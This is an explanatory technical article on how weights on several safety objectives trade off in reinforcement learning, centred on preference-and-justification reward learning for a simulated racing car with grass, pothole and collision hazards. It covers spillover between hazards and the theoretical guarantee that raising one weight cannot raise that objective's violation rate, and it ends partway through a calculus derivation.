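# Weighting Several Safety Objectives in Training: Trade-offs, Dependencies and Spillover

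## What a weight on a safety objective does

When developers train an artificial intelligence system to avoid several kinds of harm at once, they use numerical weights to set how much each kind counts. For example, a self-driving car should avoid collisions and stay on the road but still reach its destination, and a chatbot should refuse dangerous requests but remain useful for ordinary ones. Training usually works towards a single score, so developers have to combine these aims, and the weights determine how much each one contributes to the score.

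A safety objective is one kind of harm or rule-breaking that developers want training to reduce, such as collisions. Its violation rate is how often the system causes that harm or breaks that rule, measured per step, per encounter with the hazard or per response. A weight is a number that sets how much one objective counts relative to the others during training.

Much of the work on weights comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. At first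 the policy is close to random, but after many trials it may settle on something like "heater on below 70, off otherwise". Training maximises the expected return, which is the total reward over a whole run.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that driving has many aims, which concern progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. A designer has to find a measure for each and then combine the measures into one number.

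### A car, a track and three hazards

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, studied the problem in a simulation simple enough for an observer to count every mishap. They started from Car Racing, a standard test environment in which a system sees images of a car on a track that changes from run to run, and controls the steering, accelerator and brake. Their harder version, Obstacle Car Racing, adds chuckholes (potholes) that abruptly slow the car as soon as one wheel touches them, and other cars scripted to stay on the road at a fairly low speed. In a run of 1,000 steps, the car should cover as much new track as possible while avoiding the grass, the chuckholes and the other cars.

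The three violation rates have different denominators:

- The grass rate is the number of steps on the grass or the kerb, divided by all the steps in the run.
- The chuckhole rate is the number of chuckholes hit, divided by the number of chuckholes passed.
- The car rate is the number of cars hit, divided by the number of cars passed.

Suppose that in one run the car spends 20 of its 1,000 steps on the grass and hits 2 of the 10 chuckholes it passes. Its grass rate of 2% and its chuckhole rate of 20% can't be compared directly, because the first is measured per step and the second per encounter. Measured per step, the chuckhole rate is 0.2%. The per-encounter rate is still more informative than a raw count of hits, which would make a slow car look safer because it covers less track and meets fewer chuckholes.

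Kazantzidis and colleagues also report a return for each run, which adds 10 points for every new tile of track and subtracts 1 for driving on grass or kerb. They used the return only to evaluate the finished system, not to train it. It has no term for chuckholes or other cars, so hitting one lowers the return only by reducing how much track the car covers.

### Adding the scores together

Give that scoring rule a penalty for collisions and it becomes a weighted sum with one task score and two hazards:

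score = 10 × (new tiles) − 1 × (grass steps) − 50 × (collisions)

The weights are 10, 1 and 50. The 50 is invented for illustration, as are the two policies below.

| Policy | New tiles | Grass steps | Collisions | Score, collision weight 50 | Score, collision weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 250 | 40 | 2 | 2,360 | 2,260 |
| Careful | 230 | 5 | 0 | 2,295 | 2,295 |

If training can produce only these two policies, a collision weight of 50 favours the fast one and a weight of 100 favours the careful one. The switch comes at 82.5, so raising the weight from 50 to 80 would not change the policy. Switching to the careful policy also reduces grass steps from 40 to 5, even though the grass weight stays the same.

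The weights in a sum like this set how much of one objective offsets a given amount of another. If a collision loses 50 points and a tile earns 10, five extra tiles offset one collision. Knox and colleagues recommend finding these indifference points, where two outcomes score equally under the reward function, and comparing them with the risk people would accept. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, and most of the reward functions they tested failed this check and two others.

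The same scheme extends to any number of objectives. In *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Thomas and colleagues (2021) describe a version in which the user supplies a positive weight for each objective and the algorithm maximises the weighted total of the expected returns. They observe that in practice people often find a combination of weights by trial and error. They also warn against using the weighted total to test safety, since it can rise while performance on one objective gets worse. Their method therefore requires that, with high probability, the new policy do about as well as the old one on each objective.

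### A weight has a unit

How much an objective matters depends on its weight and on the unit and range of the score that the weight multiplies. With a collision weight of 90, the fast policy scores 2,500 − 40 − 180 = 2,280, which is below the careful policy's 2,295. If the developer instead records grass as a share of the run's 1,000 steps and leaves its weight at 1, the fast policy's grass penalty shrinks from 40 points to 0.04. Its score rises to about 2,320, above the careful policy's 2,300, so the preferred policy changes with every weight left as it was. The developer would have to raise the grass weight to 1,000 to restore the original trade-off. In general, a developer who divides a score by some factor must multiply its weight by the same factor to keep the trade-off the same.

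For this reason, it helps to write down the units. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) ask the designer to express each objective as a measured quantity before fitting any weights, such as trip duration in seconds, cost in dollars, or peak acceleration in metres per second squared. Each weight then has a unit too, such as points per second. They also note that only the weights' relative values matter. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking of all behaviours unchanged, so a designer with three objectives has two independent choices to make.

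Weights in published reward functions can be misleading on their own. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) has five, set by trial and error, that range from 0.01 to 20. One objective does not necessarily count 2,000 times as much as another, because the penalties the weights multiply may have quite different ranges. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) makes its weights easier to compare by converting most of its measurements to a scale that runs from 1 for no error, through 0 at a chosen tolerance, down towards −1. It gives safe distance a weight of 0.8, and progress and auxiliary terms 0.2 each, so safe distance has two-thirds of the total weight. However, the progress term is not converted, and the effect of a weight on a converted term still depends on the tolerance. Halving the tolerance makes a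 small error reduce the reward by about twice as much under the same weight.

Some methods avoid the problem by dropping weights. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) lets the designer set how far each objective may influence each policy update, so the size of the raw scores no longer matters. In a toy problem with two objectives, changing one of these settings moved the policy gradually from one action, through a mixture, to the other, whereas ordinary weights quickly drove it to a single action.

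### Learning the reward from comparisons

Many objectives are easier to recognise than to write as a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which behaviour they preferred. They used the answers to train a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour in place of a handwritten reward.

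The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. Write r(A) for the total score that the reward model gives clip A, and r(B) for the score of clip B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where e is the constant 2.718. In words, the chance that a person picks A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win.

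Each comparison gets a label: 1 if the person preferred A, 0 if they preferred B, 0.5 if they found the clips equally good. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities lie as close as possible to the labels, by minimising

−[label × log P(A over B) + (1 − label) × log P(B over A)]

summed over all comparisons. Since only differences count, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread before training a policy on them. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human error does not vanish even when one clip is far better.

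### Where a weight can enter

In a handwritten reward, the weight multiplies a measured score, as in the sums above. A learned reward has no explicit weight, and the reward model gives each clip a single score. How much a collision counts compared with a stretch of grass depends on which clips people saw and which they preferred.

Kazantzidis and colleagues put the weight into the comparison labels instead. They ask people to give a reason for each preference, and the reason determines how strong the label is. If A wins because the car in B drove onto the grass, the label might be 1; if A wins only because its car covered more track, it might be 0.75. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.75 corresponds to a score gap of about 1.1. No finite gap fully matches a label of 1, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. These weights are probabilities between 0.5 and 1, so a designer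 cannot double them all and expect the same result.

A weight can also take the form of a multiplier on a limit. The developer sets a maximum violation rate, and training raises the weight while the system exceeds that limit and lowers it while the system complies. The developer then has to decide how many collisions are too many, rather than how many tiles a collision is worth. That is often easier, though Satija and colleagues consider the need to know the thresholds in advance the major limitation of such methods. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, treat the two questions as distinct problems. Their list of nine obstacles to practical use has one entry for constraints that a system should never or rarely violate and another for rewards with several objectives.

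### Spillover

Changing the weight on one objective can change the violation rate of another, wherever the weight is applied. This effect is called spillover, and it can help or harm. In the table above it helped, since a higher weight on avoiding collisions also kept the car off the grass. Spillover has three sources, and the driving experiments include an example of each, although the third is much less certain than the other two.

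Safety objectives compete when avoiding one hazard brings the system closer to another. For example, a car that swerves wide of a chuckhole may end up on the grass beside the road. When Kazantzidis and colleagues gave grass a slightly lower weight than chuckholes, the car kept a safe distance from the chuckholes even where that meant driving more on the grass.

In carry-over, one violation physically causes another. When only the weight on hitting other cars was lowered, the car had more collisions and also hit slightly more chuckholes. The chuckhole weight had not changed, and the car steered around chuckholes no less carefully than before, but Kazantzidis and colleagues found that a collision often pushed the car towards a nearby chuckhole. Such links are common in driving. Shi and Knox give the example of trip time and collisions, which affect each other.

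A shared-learning effect occurs when training on one objective changes parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, that also govern another. The reward model in the driving experiments uses the same networks to score track covered and grass avoided, so changing the labels for one can alter the scores for the other. The closest example comes from the version of the game without obstacles, where Kazantzidis and colleagues cut the weight on ordinary driving preferences to 0.6 and left the safety weight at its maximum. This should have favoured safety even more, but the car spent a few more steps on the grass. The researchers think its driving had probably begun to deteriorate in general. A shared-learning effect would produce that pattern, but the increase was small and they did not examine the networks to confirm the cause.

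## Weighting the reasons people give for their preferences

In the driving experiments, Kazantzidis and colleagues use a method called DROPJ (Dream-World Reward Learning from One-Shot Human Preferences and Justifications). A justification is the reason a person gives for preferring one clip over another. Each justification has a weight, which sets the strength of the label on that comparison.

*How to Train Your Agent* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea in a simpler setting, a small grid of land and water where an agent had to find the fastest route to a goal and died if it stepped into the water. Before many of its moves, the agent proposed two actions and asked a person which was better and whether either would be fatal. If the person warned that an action would be fatal, the preference got a label of 1 for the first action or 0 for the second. Without a warning,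 the label was 0.75 or 0.25.

Over 1,000 simulated runs, an older method that asked only for preferences led to an average of 0.07 deaths per run before the agent found the best route. Warnings cut this to 0.04. When the agent also asked about moves it had not proposed, the figure fell to 0.02. Ordinary trial-and-error learning led to at least 20 deaths. Eight volunteers then trained a small mobile robot the same way, in about five minutes on average. These results suggest that separating fatal mistakes from ordinary ones helps. The researchers kept the same label values in every run with warnings, so the results can't show what happens when a designer changes the weights.

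### How DROPJ works

DROPJ extends the idea to video clips and to several hazards at once. It starts from recordings of past driving that contain no rewards. Kazantzidis and colleagues made theirs by playing the original game 600 times without obstacles and 800 times with chuckholes and cars. They use the recordings to train a world model, which is a learned simulator. Its encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, 32 in the plain game and 64 in the harder one. A second network uses that list, the driver's action and a memory of earlier steps to predict the next list. The recordings have to include some accidents so that the simulator can learn to predict them.

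A person then plays the game inside the simulator with the arrow keys, sometimes driving dangerously on purpose. Ten episodes of about 30 seconds each were enough for the plain game, and the researchers used 60 for the harder one. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2020) tested an earlier method on the same racing game in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. That method produces its clips by computer optimisation rather than from a person's play. When Kazantzidis and colleagues ran it, each 50-step clip took more than three minutes to generate, while the person waited.

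Next, the program draws random pairs of 20-step clips from these episodes, and the person says which clip is better and why, or skips the pair if the choice is unclear. The researchers used 500 comparisons for the plain game, 1,000 with chuckholes and 1,500 with chuckholes and cars. Giving reasons added little time. Answers averaged 7.4 seconds without a reason, 7.9 seconds with one hazard to consider and 9.1 seconds with three. The answers become labels that train the reward model through the Bradley–Terry formula.

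Finally, a planner drives the car in the real game. Every four steps it generates 15 possible action sequences, each 15 steps long. It runs each sequence in the simulator, adds up the reward model's scores and carries out the first four actions of the best sequence. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues give an example in *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, the conference version of the work. Steering right for one step and then driving straight scored 0.80, driving straight throughout scored 0.63, and steering right throughout scored −1.55, so the planner began with the brief right turn.

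New weights change only the labels. The researchers can recompute the labels from the recorded answers and retrain the reward model without changing the simulator or the planner.

### How a reason becomes a label

When grass is the only hazard, the person first says whether each clip is safe. If only one is safe, it is preferred automatically and the safety weight sets the label. If neither is safe, the label is 0.5. If both are safe, the person chooses between them for some other reason, such as covering more track, and the default weight sets the label.

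With several hazards, a clip may contain more than one mishap. Kazantzidis and colleagues rank the reasons by severity, with hitting a car first, then hitting a chuckhole, then driving on grass, then the default reason. The person names the most severe reason that applies to either clip, and only that reason's weight counts:

- label = w if the person prefers clip A
- label = 1 − w if the person prefers clip B
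- label = 0.5 if the person finds them equally good or bad

Here w is the weight of the most severe reason.

Suppose the car in clip A hits a chuckhole and another car, while the car in clip B stays safely on the road. The person prefers B and gives "car" as the reason. If the car weight is 0.98, the label is 1 − 0.98 = 0.02. Training then adjusts the reward model towards predicting a 2% chance that a person would prefer A and a 98% chance that they would prefer B. The label would be the same if the car had hit three chuckholes or none.

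The researchers designed this rule for weights that never rise as severity falls, so that hitting a car counts at least as much as driving on grass. Many of the settings they later tested break that order. For example, with a grass weight of 1 and a car weight of 0.98, a clip that shows only driving on grass gets a label of 0 against a safe clip. If the same clip also shows a crash, the reason becomes "car" and the label becomes 0.02, so the worse driving is rejected slightly less strongly.

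### The reward gap behind each weight

A label is a probability, but the planner works with scores. To convert one into the other, set the Bradley–Terry probability equal to the weight and solve for the difference between the two clips' scores:

w = 1 / (1 + e^−gap), so gap = ln(w / (1 − w))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The result is the target gap, the lead in score at which the reward model's prediction matches the label exactly.

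| Weight | Odds that a person prefers the better clip | Target gap in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 0.98 | 49 to 1 | 3.89 |
| 1 | certain | no finite gap |

The same change in weight can change the target score gap by very different amounts. Lowering a weight from 0.75 to 0.73 shrinks the target gap only from 1.10 to 0.99, but lowering it from 1 to 0.98 replaces an unbounded target gap with one of 3.89.

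For each comparison, training adjusts the gap between the two scores with a strength equal to the label minus the current prediction. Suppose the safer clip already leads by 6 points, which gives a prediction of 0.9975. With a label of 1, training still widens the gap, but only with a strength of 0.0025. With a label of 0.98, it narrows the gap with a strength of 0.0175, about seven times as much. Unlike a weight of 1, a weight of 0.98 therefore limits how much the reward model learns from that kind of mishap. In practice the gap stays finite even with a weight of 1, because training eventually stops and the same network has to fit hundreds of other comparisons.

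Finite targets can also contradict one another. Suppose clip A covers more track than clip B, clip B covers more than clip C, and a person compares all three pairs with a default weight of 0.75. Each label sets a target lead of 1.10 for the clip that covers more track. But if A leads B by 1.10 and B leads C by 1.10, then A leads C by 2.20, so training can't match all three targets and has to compromise. Weights of 1 avoid the conflict because all three leads can keep growing.

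### Results with grass as the only hazard

Kazantzidis and colleagues trained a reward model for each of 16 combinations of default and safety weight in the plain game, using 500 comparisons. They give the average results in the conference version. Each cell below shows the grass rate, followed by the return.

| Default weight | Safety weight 0.6 | Safety weight 0.75 | Safety weight 0.9 | Safety weight 1 |
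|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.475; 446 | 0.214; 1,082 | 0.131; 1,272 | 0.002; 1,986 |
| 0.75 | 0.509; −235 | 0.192; 1,014 | 0.117; 1,332 | 0.000; 2,097 |
| 0.9 | 0.567; −365 | 0.536; −173 | 0.217; 1,095 | 0.011; 2,034 |
| 1 | 0.765; −658 | 0.788; −689 | 0.192; 547 | 0.063; 2,423 |

With the default weight at 0.75, raising the safety weight cut the car's grass steps from 509 in every 1,000 to 192, then 117, then none. Its return rose from −235 to 2,097, mostly because it covered more track. Since a new tile earns 10 points and a grass step loses 1, the averages imply about 27 tiles per run at the lowest safety weight and 210 at the highest. A car that has left the road can't collect many tiles, so up to this point safety and progress increased together.

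The last increase, from 0.9 to 1, had a large effect in every row. It cut the grass rate from 0.217 to 0.011 when the default weight was 0.9, and nearly doubled the return. This may be because the target gap, which was 2.20 before this increase, has no finite limit after it.

Kazantzidis and colleagues conclude that a higher safety weight improves safety whatever the default weight. The one small exception in the table is at a default weight of 1, where raising the safety weight from 0.6 to 0.75 increased the grass rate from 0.765 to 0.788. Both cars barely drove, covering around ten tiles per run, so the difference probably means little.

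Among the four settings with equal weights, the return rose from 446 with both weights at 0.6 to 2,423 with both at 1. This is more surprising, because the planner picks the highest score, and multiplying every score by the same number would not change its choice. If only the ratio between the weights mattered, all four settings should have produced similar driving. Contradictory targets may partly explain the difference, although the researchers did not test this. A designer therefore can't read the balance between two justification weights from their ratio, the way one can with the weights in an ordinary sum.

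### Safety against speed

With both weights at 1, reasons don't affect the labels, and the method becomes ordinary preference learning with ties allowed. This setting had the highest return in the grid, 2,423, and a grass rate of 0.063. Lowering the default weight to 0.75 removed the grass driving and reduced the return to 2,097. The car covered about 39 fewer tiles per run and avoided 63 grass steps. The researchers saw it slow down carefully for turns, whereas cars trained without reasons often kept going and ran briefly onto the grass or spun.

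Kazantzidis and colleagues tested this comparison for statistical significance. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two systems performed alike, was 0.0058 for the return and 0.0215 for the grass rate. The researchers suggest using plain preferences for something like a car race and safety reasons for a city centre.

A lower default weight also limits the damage from careless answers. If a person picks the wrong clip when both are safe, the label changes from 0.75 to 0.25 with a default weight of 0.75, but from 1 to 0 with a default weight of 1. When the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the return of the system with reasons fell less than the returns of the systems without them, and its grass rate stayed near its minimum. Mistakes about unsafe clips were much more harmful. The system with reasons partly withstood error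 rates of up to 10% in those answers, but broke down above 15%.

### Does a higher safety weight guarantee priority?

The researchers also argue mathematically, in their Theorem 1, that a reward model learned with safety reasons will put safe behaviour ahead of other aims as long as the safety weight exceeds the default weight. The proof depends on the pull described above. Suppose the reward model predicts 0.5 for a pair of clips, meaning that people are equally likely to prefer either one. With a safety weight of 1 and a default weight of 0.75, a safety comparison pulls with a strength of 0.5 and a default comparison with 0.25, so the safety comparison has twice the influence on the next update.

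This advantage does not hold throughout training. Once the model predicts 0.9 for the safety comparison, that comparison's gradient falls to 0.1, while a default comparison still predicted at 0.5 has a gradient of 0.25. The conference version claims without qualification that safety comparisons have a stronger gradient. The later version correctly limits the claim to uncertain predictions but keeps the theorem's broad conclusion.

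The number of comparisons also matters, because training adds up their effects on the model. When the model gives both options in each comparison even odds, two default comparisons balance one safety comparison. In the plain game, two people each went through the same 600 pairs. Of these, 325 involved unsafe driving, 103 involved only safe driving, and both people skipped the other 172. Safety comparisons outnumbered the others by about three to one, which gave safety an advantage beyond its higher weight. A set of clips with mostly safe driving would shift the balance away from safety.

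Under strict priority, no gain on a lower objective can justify a loss on a higher one. Training would not produce this even if it matched every label perfectly, because the reward model would still trade one objective against another. Suppose the grass weight is 0.95, the default weight is 0.75, and the clips reproduce the target gaps exactly. Avoiding the grass is then worth 2.94 points, and an ordinary advantage, such as covering more track, is worth 1.10. Three ordinary advantages add up to 3.30, so a plan with all three and one lapse onto the grass scores higher than a plan with none of the advantages and no lapse. The planner's short horizon may leave no room for three such advantages at once, but the reward model does not rule out the trade. A safety weight of 1 increases the penalty for a lapse, but the trained penalty is still finite.

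The grid supports reading Theorem 1 as a reason to expect more emphasis on safety, though how much more has to be found by experiment. With a safety weight of 0.9 and a default weight of 0.75, the theorem's condition holds, yet the car spent 117 of every 1,000 steps on the grass. With a safety weight of 1, the car came much closer to giving safety strict priority. When the researchers narrowed the road or added very sharp turns, it usually tried to stay on the road even if that meant stopping.

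DROPJ puts safety and progress into the same score, so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar note in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* that earlier methods for safe learning from human feedback typically train one model for reward and another for the cost of unsafe behaviour, then apply constraints. This design lets a developer set a firm limit on violations.

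### Adding chuckholes

Kazantzidis and colleagues used the harder game to test whether weights can also set priorities among hazards. They first added chuckholes but no other cars. This subsection lists the weights in the order default, grass, chuckhole.

Lowering the weight on progress, from (1, 1, 1) to (0.75, 1, 1), reduced both the grass rate and the chuckhole rate. Unlike in the plain game, it also improved the return, partly because the car with equal weights got stuck in chuckholes more often, lost time and made less progress.

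From there, cutting one safety weight slightly shifted the balance as the researchers intended. With (0.75, 1, 0.95), the car almost never left the road but hit more chuckholes. It nearly stopped hitting chuckholes with (0.75, 0.95, 1) but spent more time on the grass. The cut from 1 to 0.95 is larger than it looks because it sets the target gap at 2.94 for one hazard, while the other, still weighted 1, has no finite target.

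When the researchers cut the grass or chuckhole weight sharply, to around 0.6, the balance shifted and the return also dropped. With a low grass weight, the car did little to stay on the road and got lost. With a low chuckhole weight, it kept getting stuck. Both hazards affect how far the car can travel, so setting either weight too low eventually harms the task too.

### Adding other cars

When other cars are on the track, the four weights are listed in the order default, grass, chuckhole, car. The researchers used (1, 1, 1, 1) as their reference and described how each rate changed relative to it.

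| Weights | Grass rate | Chuckhole rate | Car rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 1, 1, 1) | higher | higher | lower |
| (1, 1, 0.98, 0.98) | almost zero | higher | higher |
| (1, 0.98, 1, 1) | higher | very low | zero |
| (1, 1, 1, 0.98) | lower | slightly higher | higher |
| (1, 1, 0.98, 1) | slightly lower | higher | slightly higher |

The settings (1, 1, 0.98, 0.98) and (1, 0.98, 1, 1) worked as intended. Lowering the weights on both kinds of obstacle kept the car off the grass, but it hit more obstacles. Lowering the grass weight made it steer wide of obstacles, onto the grass if necessary, and it hit no cars. The car has to avoid both the obstacles and the grass within the same strip of road, so a designer has to expect some trade-off between the two.

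In the game with chuckholes only, lowering the default weight to 0.75 had reduced both the grass rate and the chuckhole rate, but with cars present, the same change raised both and reduced only the car rate. The return was slightly below 2,000 either way.

Kazantzidis and colleagues returned the default weight to 1 because answers under the default reason had begun to carry information about safety. Suppose a clip ends with the car heading straight for an obstacle, just before hitting it. People tend to prefer the other clip, but there is no collision to name, so the answer is recorded under the default reason. Lowering the default weight then weakens what the reward model learns about avoiding obstacles.

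Their explanation fits the higher chuckhole rate but not the lower rate of car collisions, since weaker lessons about approaching obstacles should have raised that too. It also doesn't explain the extra grass driving. Whatever the full cause, a category that looks like "everything except safety" can affect safety when the clips are too short to show how a dangerous situation ends.

### When one hit leads to another

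The setting (1, 1, 1, 0.98), which lowers only the car weight, is the earlier example of carry-over. The car drove on the grass less, as expected, but the extra collisions also seemed to push it into slightly more chuckholes. When the researchers lowered the car weight further, to 0.75, the effect was clearer, and frequent collisions pushed the car off its route.

Kazantzidis and colleagues reached this explanation by watching the runs. They do not report how many chuckhole hits followed a collision, and the labelling rule allows another explanation. If a clip shows the car hitting both another car and a chuckhole, the answer is recorded only as "car". If the researchers kept those answers when they lowered the car weight, each such comparison would have counted for less, and the reward model would have learned less from it about chuckholes too. The chuckhole rate could then rise even if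 no collision pushed the car into a chuckhole. How much this matters depends on how many clips contained both kinds of hit, which they also do not report.

In the reverse case, the researchers lowered only the chuckhole weight, using (1, 1, 0.98, 1). The car hit more chuckholes, as expected, but it also had slightly more collisions with other cars. A chuckhole slows the car abruptly, and the scripted cars then run into the car more often. The labelling rule can't be the cause in the same way here, because any clip with a collision still got its label from the car weight, which had not changed. Lowering the chuckhole weight further, to 0.75, strengthened the effect.

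Collisions and chuckholes affect each other through different physical mechanisms. A collision pushes the car sideways into a chuckhole, while a chuckhole leaves the car slow and in the way of traffic. The two effects need not be equally strong, and in these runs the researchers found that the effect of chuckholes on collisions was weaker.

Kazantzidis and colleagues conclude that if the safety aspects are independent, justification weights are a straightforward way to prioritize one over another. If the aspects depend on each other, the weights can still shift the emphasis, but the designer has to set them carefully because of carry-over. "Independent" has to have a narrow meaning here, because grass and obstacles already affected each other in the settings that worked as intended, where avoiding one brought the car closer to the other. With carry-over, however, a lower weight on one hazard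 can make a second hazard worse, when a designer who thinks only of competition would expect it to improve.

The researchers hope that standard weights will emerge for common tasks and that operators will adjust them for local conditions. They mention learning the weights automatically as future work. Standard weights may be hard to transfer because the effect of a weight of 0.98 depends on how many comparisons involve each hazard, what the clips show and how long training lasts. The same weight could produce different driving with another set of clips.

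### How strong the evidence is

The researchers evaluated each trained model over ten runs, on tracks that changed each time. Ten runs are enough to detect a fall in the grass rate from 0.509 to zero, but they are much less useful for detecting an increase described as slight. If a car passed ten chuckholes in each run and hit 20% of them, ten runs would give 100 encounters. Even if these were all independent, chance would typically move the measured rate by about four percentage points, and the difference between two such cars by almost six.

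Kazantzidis and colleagues ran significance tests only for their questions about the plain game, comparing the best model from each method. Picking the best model tends to make every method look better, so the p-values may seem somewhat stronger than they should. For the runs with chuckholes and cars, they show the spread of results and describe the differences without testing them. The evidence for carry-over therefore consists of small changes in rates, the larger effects at a weight of 0.75 and what the researchers saw in the runs.

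Only one person labelled the main experiments, and a second repeated all the comparisons for the plain game with reasons. Excluding skipped pairs, they disagreed on about 2% of the pairs with unsafe driving and 23% of the pairs in which both clips were safe. The system trained on the second person's answers had an average return of 2,086 and a grass rate of zero, almost the same as the original. It drove close to the edge of the road slightly more often, probably because the second person accepted more borderline cases as safe. No second person repeated the comparisons for the harder game.

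The test with that second labeller is also the only one in which the researchers retrained a weight setting with the full simulator and a fresh set of honest answers. They retrained the plain-game system on deliberately corrupted answers, and with simulators built from only 25 or 10 recordings. With 25 recordings, giving reasons still helped. They don't report training any setting several times on the same answers from different random starting points. *DROPJ*, the code repository by ilkaza, supplies trained models and example weights, but its instructions do not mention random seeds or repeated training.

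Repeated training matters because a neural network's starting point can change what it learns. Two reward models trained with the same weights and answers might produce somewhat different driving. All ten evaluation runs for a setting use the same reward model, so they measure how much the driving varies from track to track, but not how much it would change if the model were trained again. The difference between two rounds of training could be as large as the small rise in chuckhole hits at (1, 1, 1, 0.98).

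## Predicting what a change of weight will do

Before retraining with a new weight, a designer would like to know which violation rates will fall and which will rise. Theory offers one firm prediction, called the own-rate guarantee. If the training score is a weighted sum of violation rates, with lower scores better, and training always finds the best policy for the weights it receives, then raising one weight while leaving the others unchanged can't raise that objective's violation rate.

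### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose the designer raises the weight on collisions from w to W. Let x be the collision rate of the best policy before the change and X the rate of the best policy after it. Let r and R be the two policies' weighted totals for everything else in the score, including any penalty for slow progress.

The old policy is the best one at the old weight, so the new policy can't beat it there:

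r + w × x ≤ R + w × X

The new policy is the best one at the new weight, so the old policy can't beat it there:

R + W × X ≤ r + W × x

Adding the two lines and cancelling r and R leaves

(W − w) × (X − x) ≤ 0

Since W is larger than w, the new collision rate X can't be higher than the old rate x. The argument requires only that each policy is the best at its own weight. In *Trade-off Invariance Principle for minimizers of regularized functionals*, Fornasier, Klemenc and Scagliotti (2024) prove the result for any set of options, without assuming that the rates are smooth or convex. They also extend it to cases where no best option exists and training can only approach the lowest possible score.

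The same two lines imply that if the collision rate falls by some amount, the rest of the score gets worse by at least w times that amount and at most W times. So if the old weight was above zero and the collision rate falls, some other weighted term must get worse. If the score has only two terms, that is the non-collision term. With three or more, at least one must get worse while the others may get worse, stay the same or improve, and the theory doesn't predict which terms will do which. The term that gets worse need not be a hazard. For example, the car might cover less track.

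The guarantee also covers only one weight at a time. When several weights change, the theory guarantees only that the changes in weight, each multiplied by the change in that objective's rate, add up to zero or less. An objective's rate can therefore rise even though its weight went up. This is easy to overlook when the weights have to sum to 1. Shrinking all the other weights in proportion is harmless because only the ratios between weights matter, as Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026) prove in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*. Taking the whole increase from one other objective changes two ratios at once, so the guarantee no longer applies.

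A similar problem arises when one weight covers several hazards. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained simulated robots on a mixture of task reward and the number of safety constraints satisfied at each step, and varied the share given to the constraints. In their cart-and-pole task, the constraints limit the cart's position, the cart's acceleration and the speed of the pole near its balance point. The guarantee applies only to the total number of violations, so the cart could break one constraint more often while the total falls. The researchers therefore recommend tracking each objective separately, and they plotted the violations of each constraint.

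### An example with three hazards

Suppose training can produce only three driving policies, with these invented violation rates in per cent. Lower scores are better.

| Policy | Grass | Chuckhole | Car | Score, all weights 1 | Score, car weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 | 3 | 19 | 16.75 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 13.5 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 12 | 22 | 13 |

With equal weights, B has the lowest score. Cutting the car weight to 0.25 gives C the lowest score. The car rate then rises from 6 to 12, which is consistent with the guarantee. The grass rate falls from 6 to 1, and the chuckhole rate rises from 6 to 9 even though the chuckhole weight did not change.

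The scoring rule alone did not determine whether the chuckhole rate would rise or fall. If C had rates of (9, 1, 12) instead of (1, 9, 12), its score would be the same at every car weight, so training would switch to it at the same point. Chuckhole hits would then fall from 6 to 1, and grass driving would rise from 6 to 9. To predict the direction, the designer needs to know which policies are available as well as the weights.

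The move from B to C has the same signs as the driving result that Kazantzidis and colleagues attributed to carry-over. Here the only evidence is a list of rates, which isn't enough to establish that one hazard causes the other.

The car weight has two tipping points, 1/3 and 4/3. C is best below 1/3, B is best between the two, and A is best above 4/3. At exactly 1/3, B and C tie with a score of 14. Klemenc and Scagliotti show that such ties are exceptional. For almost every set of weights, all the best policies have the same rates, even if they differ in other ways. This gives a rough check on training. If two runs with identical weights end with clearly different true rates, either the weights lie close to a tipping point or at least one run did not find the best policy.

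### Small changes in a smooth problem

If a neural network's violation rates change smoothly as its parameters change, calculus can predict how a small change in one objective's weight will affect that objective and the others.

The gradient of a rate, g, lists how fast the rate rises as each parameter increases. The curvature of the weighted sum, H, is a square table that describes how the slope of the sum changes as the parameters move. When training has reached a minimum, the weighted gradients cancel. Raising weight i by a small amount adds a little more of that objective's gradient and upsets the balance. The parameters then shift until the slope is zero again, which takes a shift of −H⁻¹gᵢ for each unit of weight. Multiplying the shift by another rate's gradient gives the effect on that rate:

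change in rate j per unit of weight i = −gⱼ H⁻¹ gᵢ

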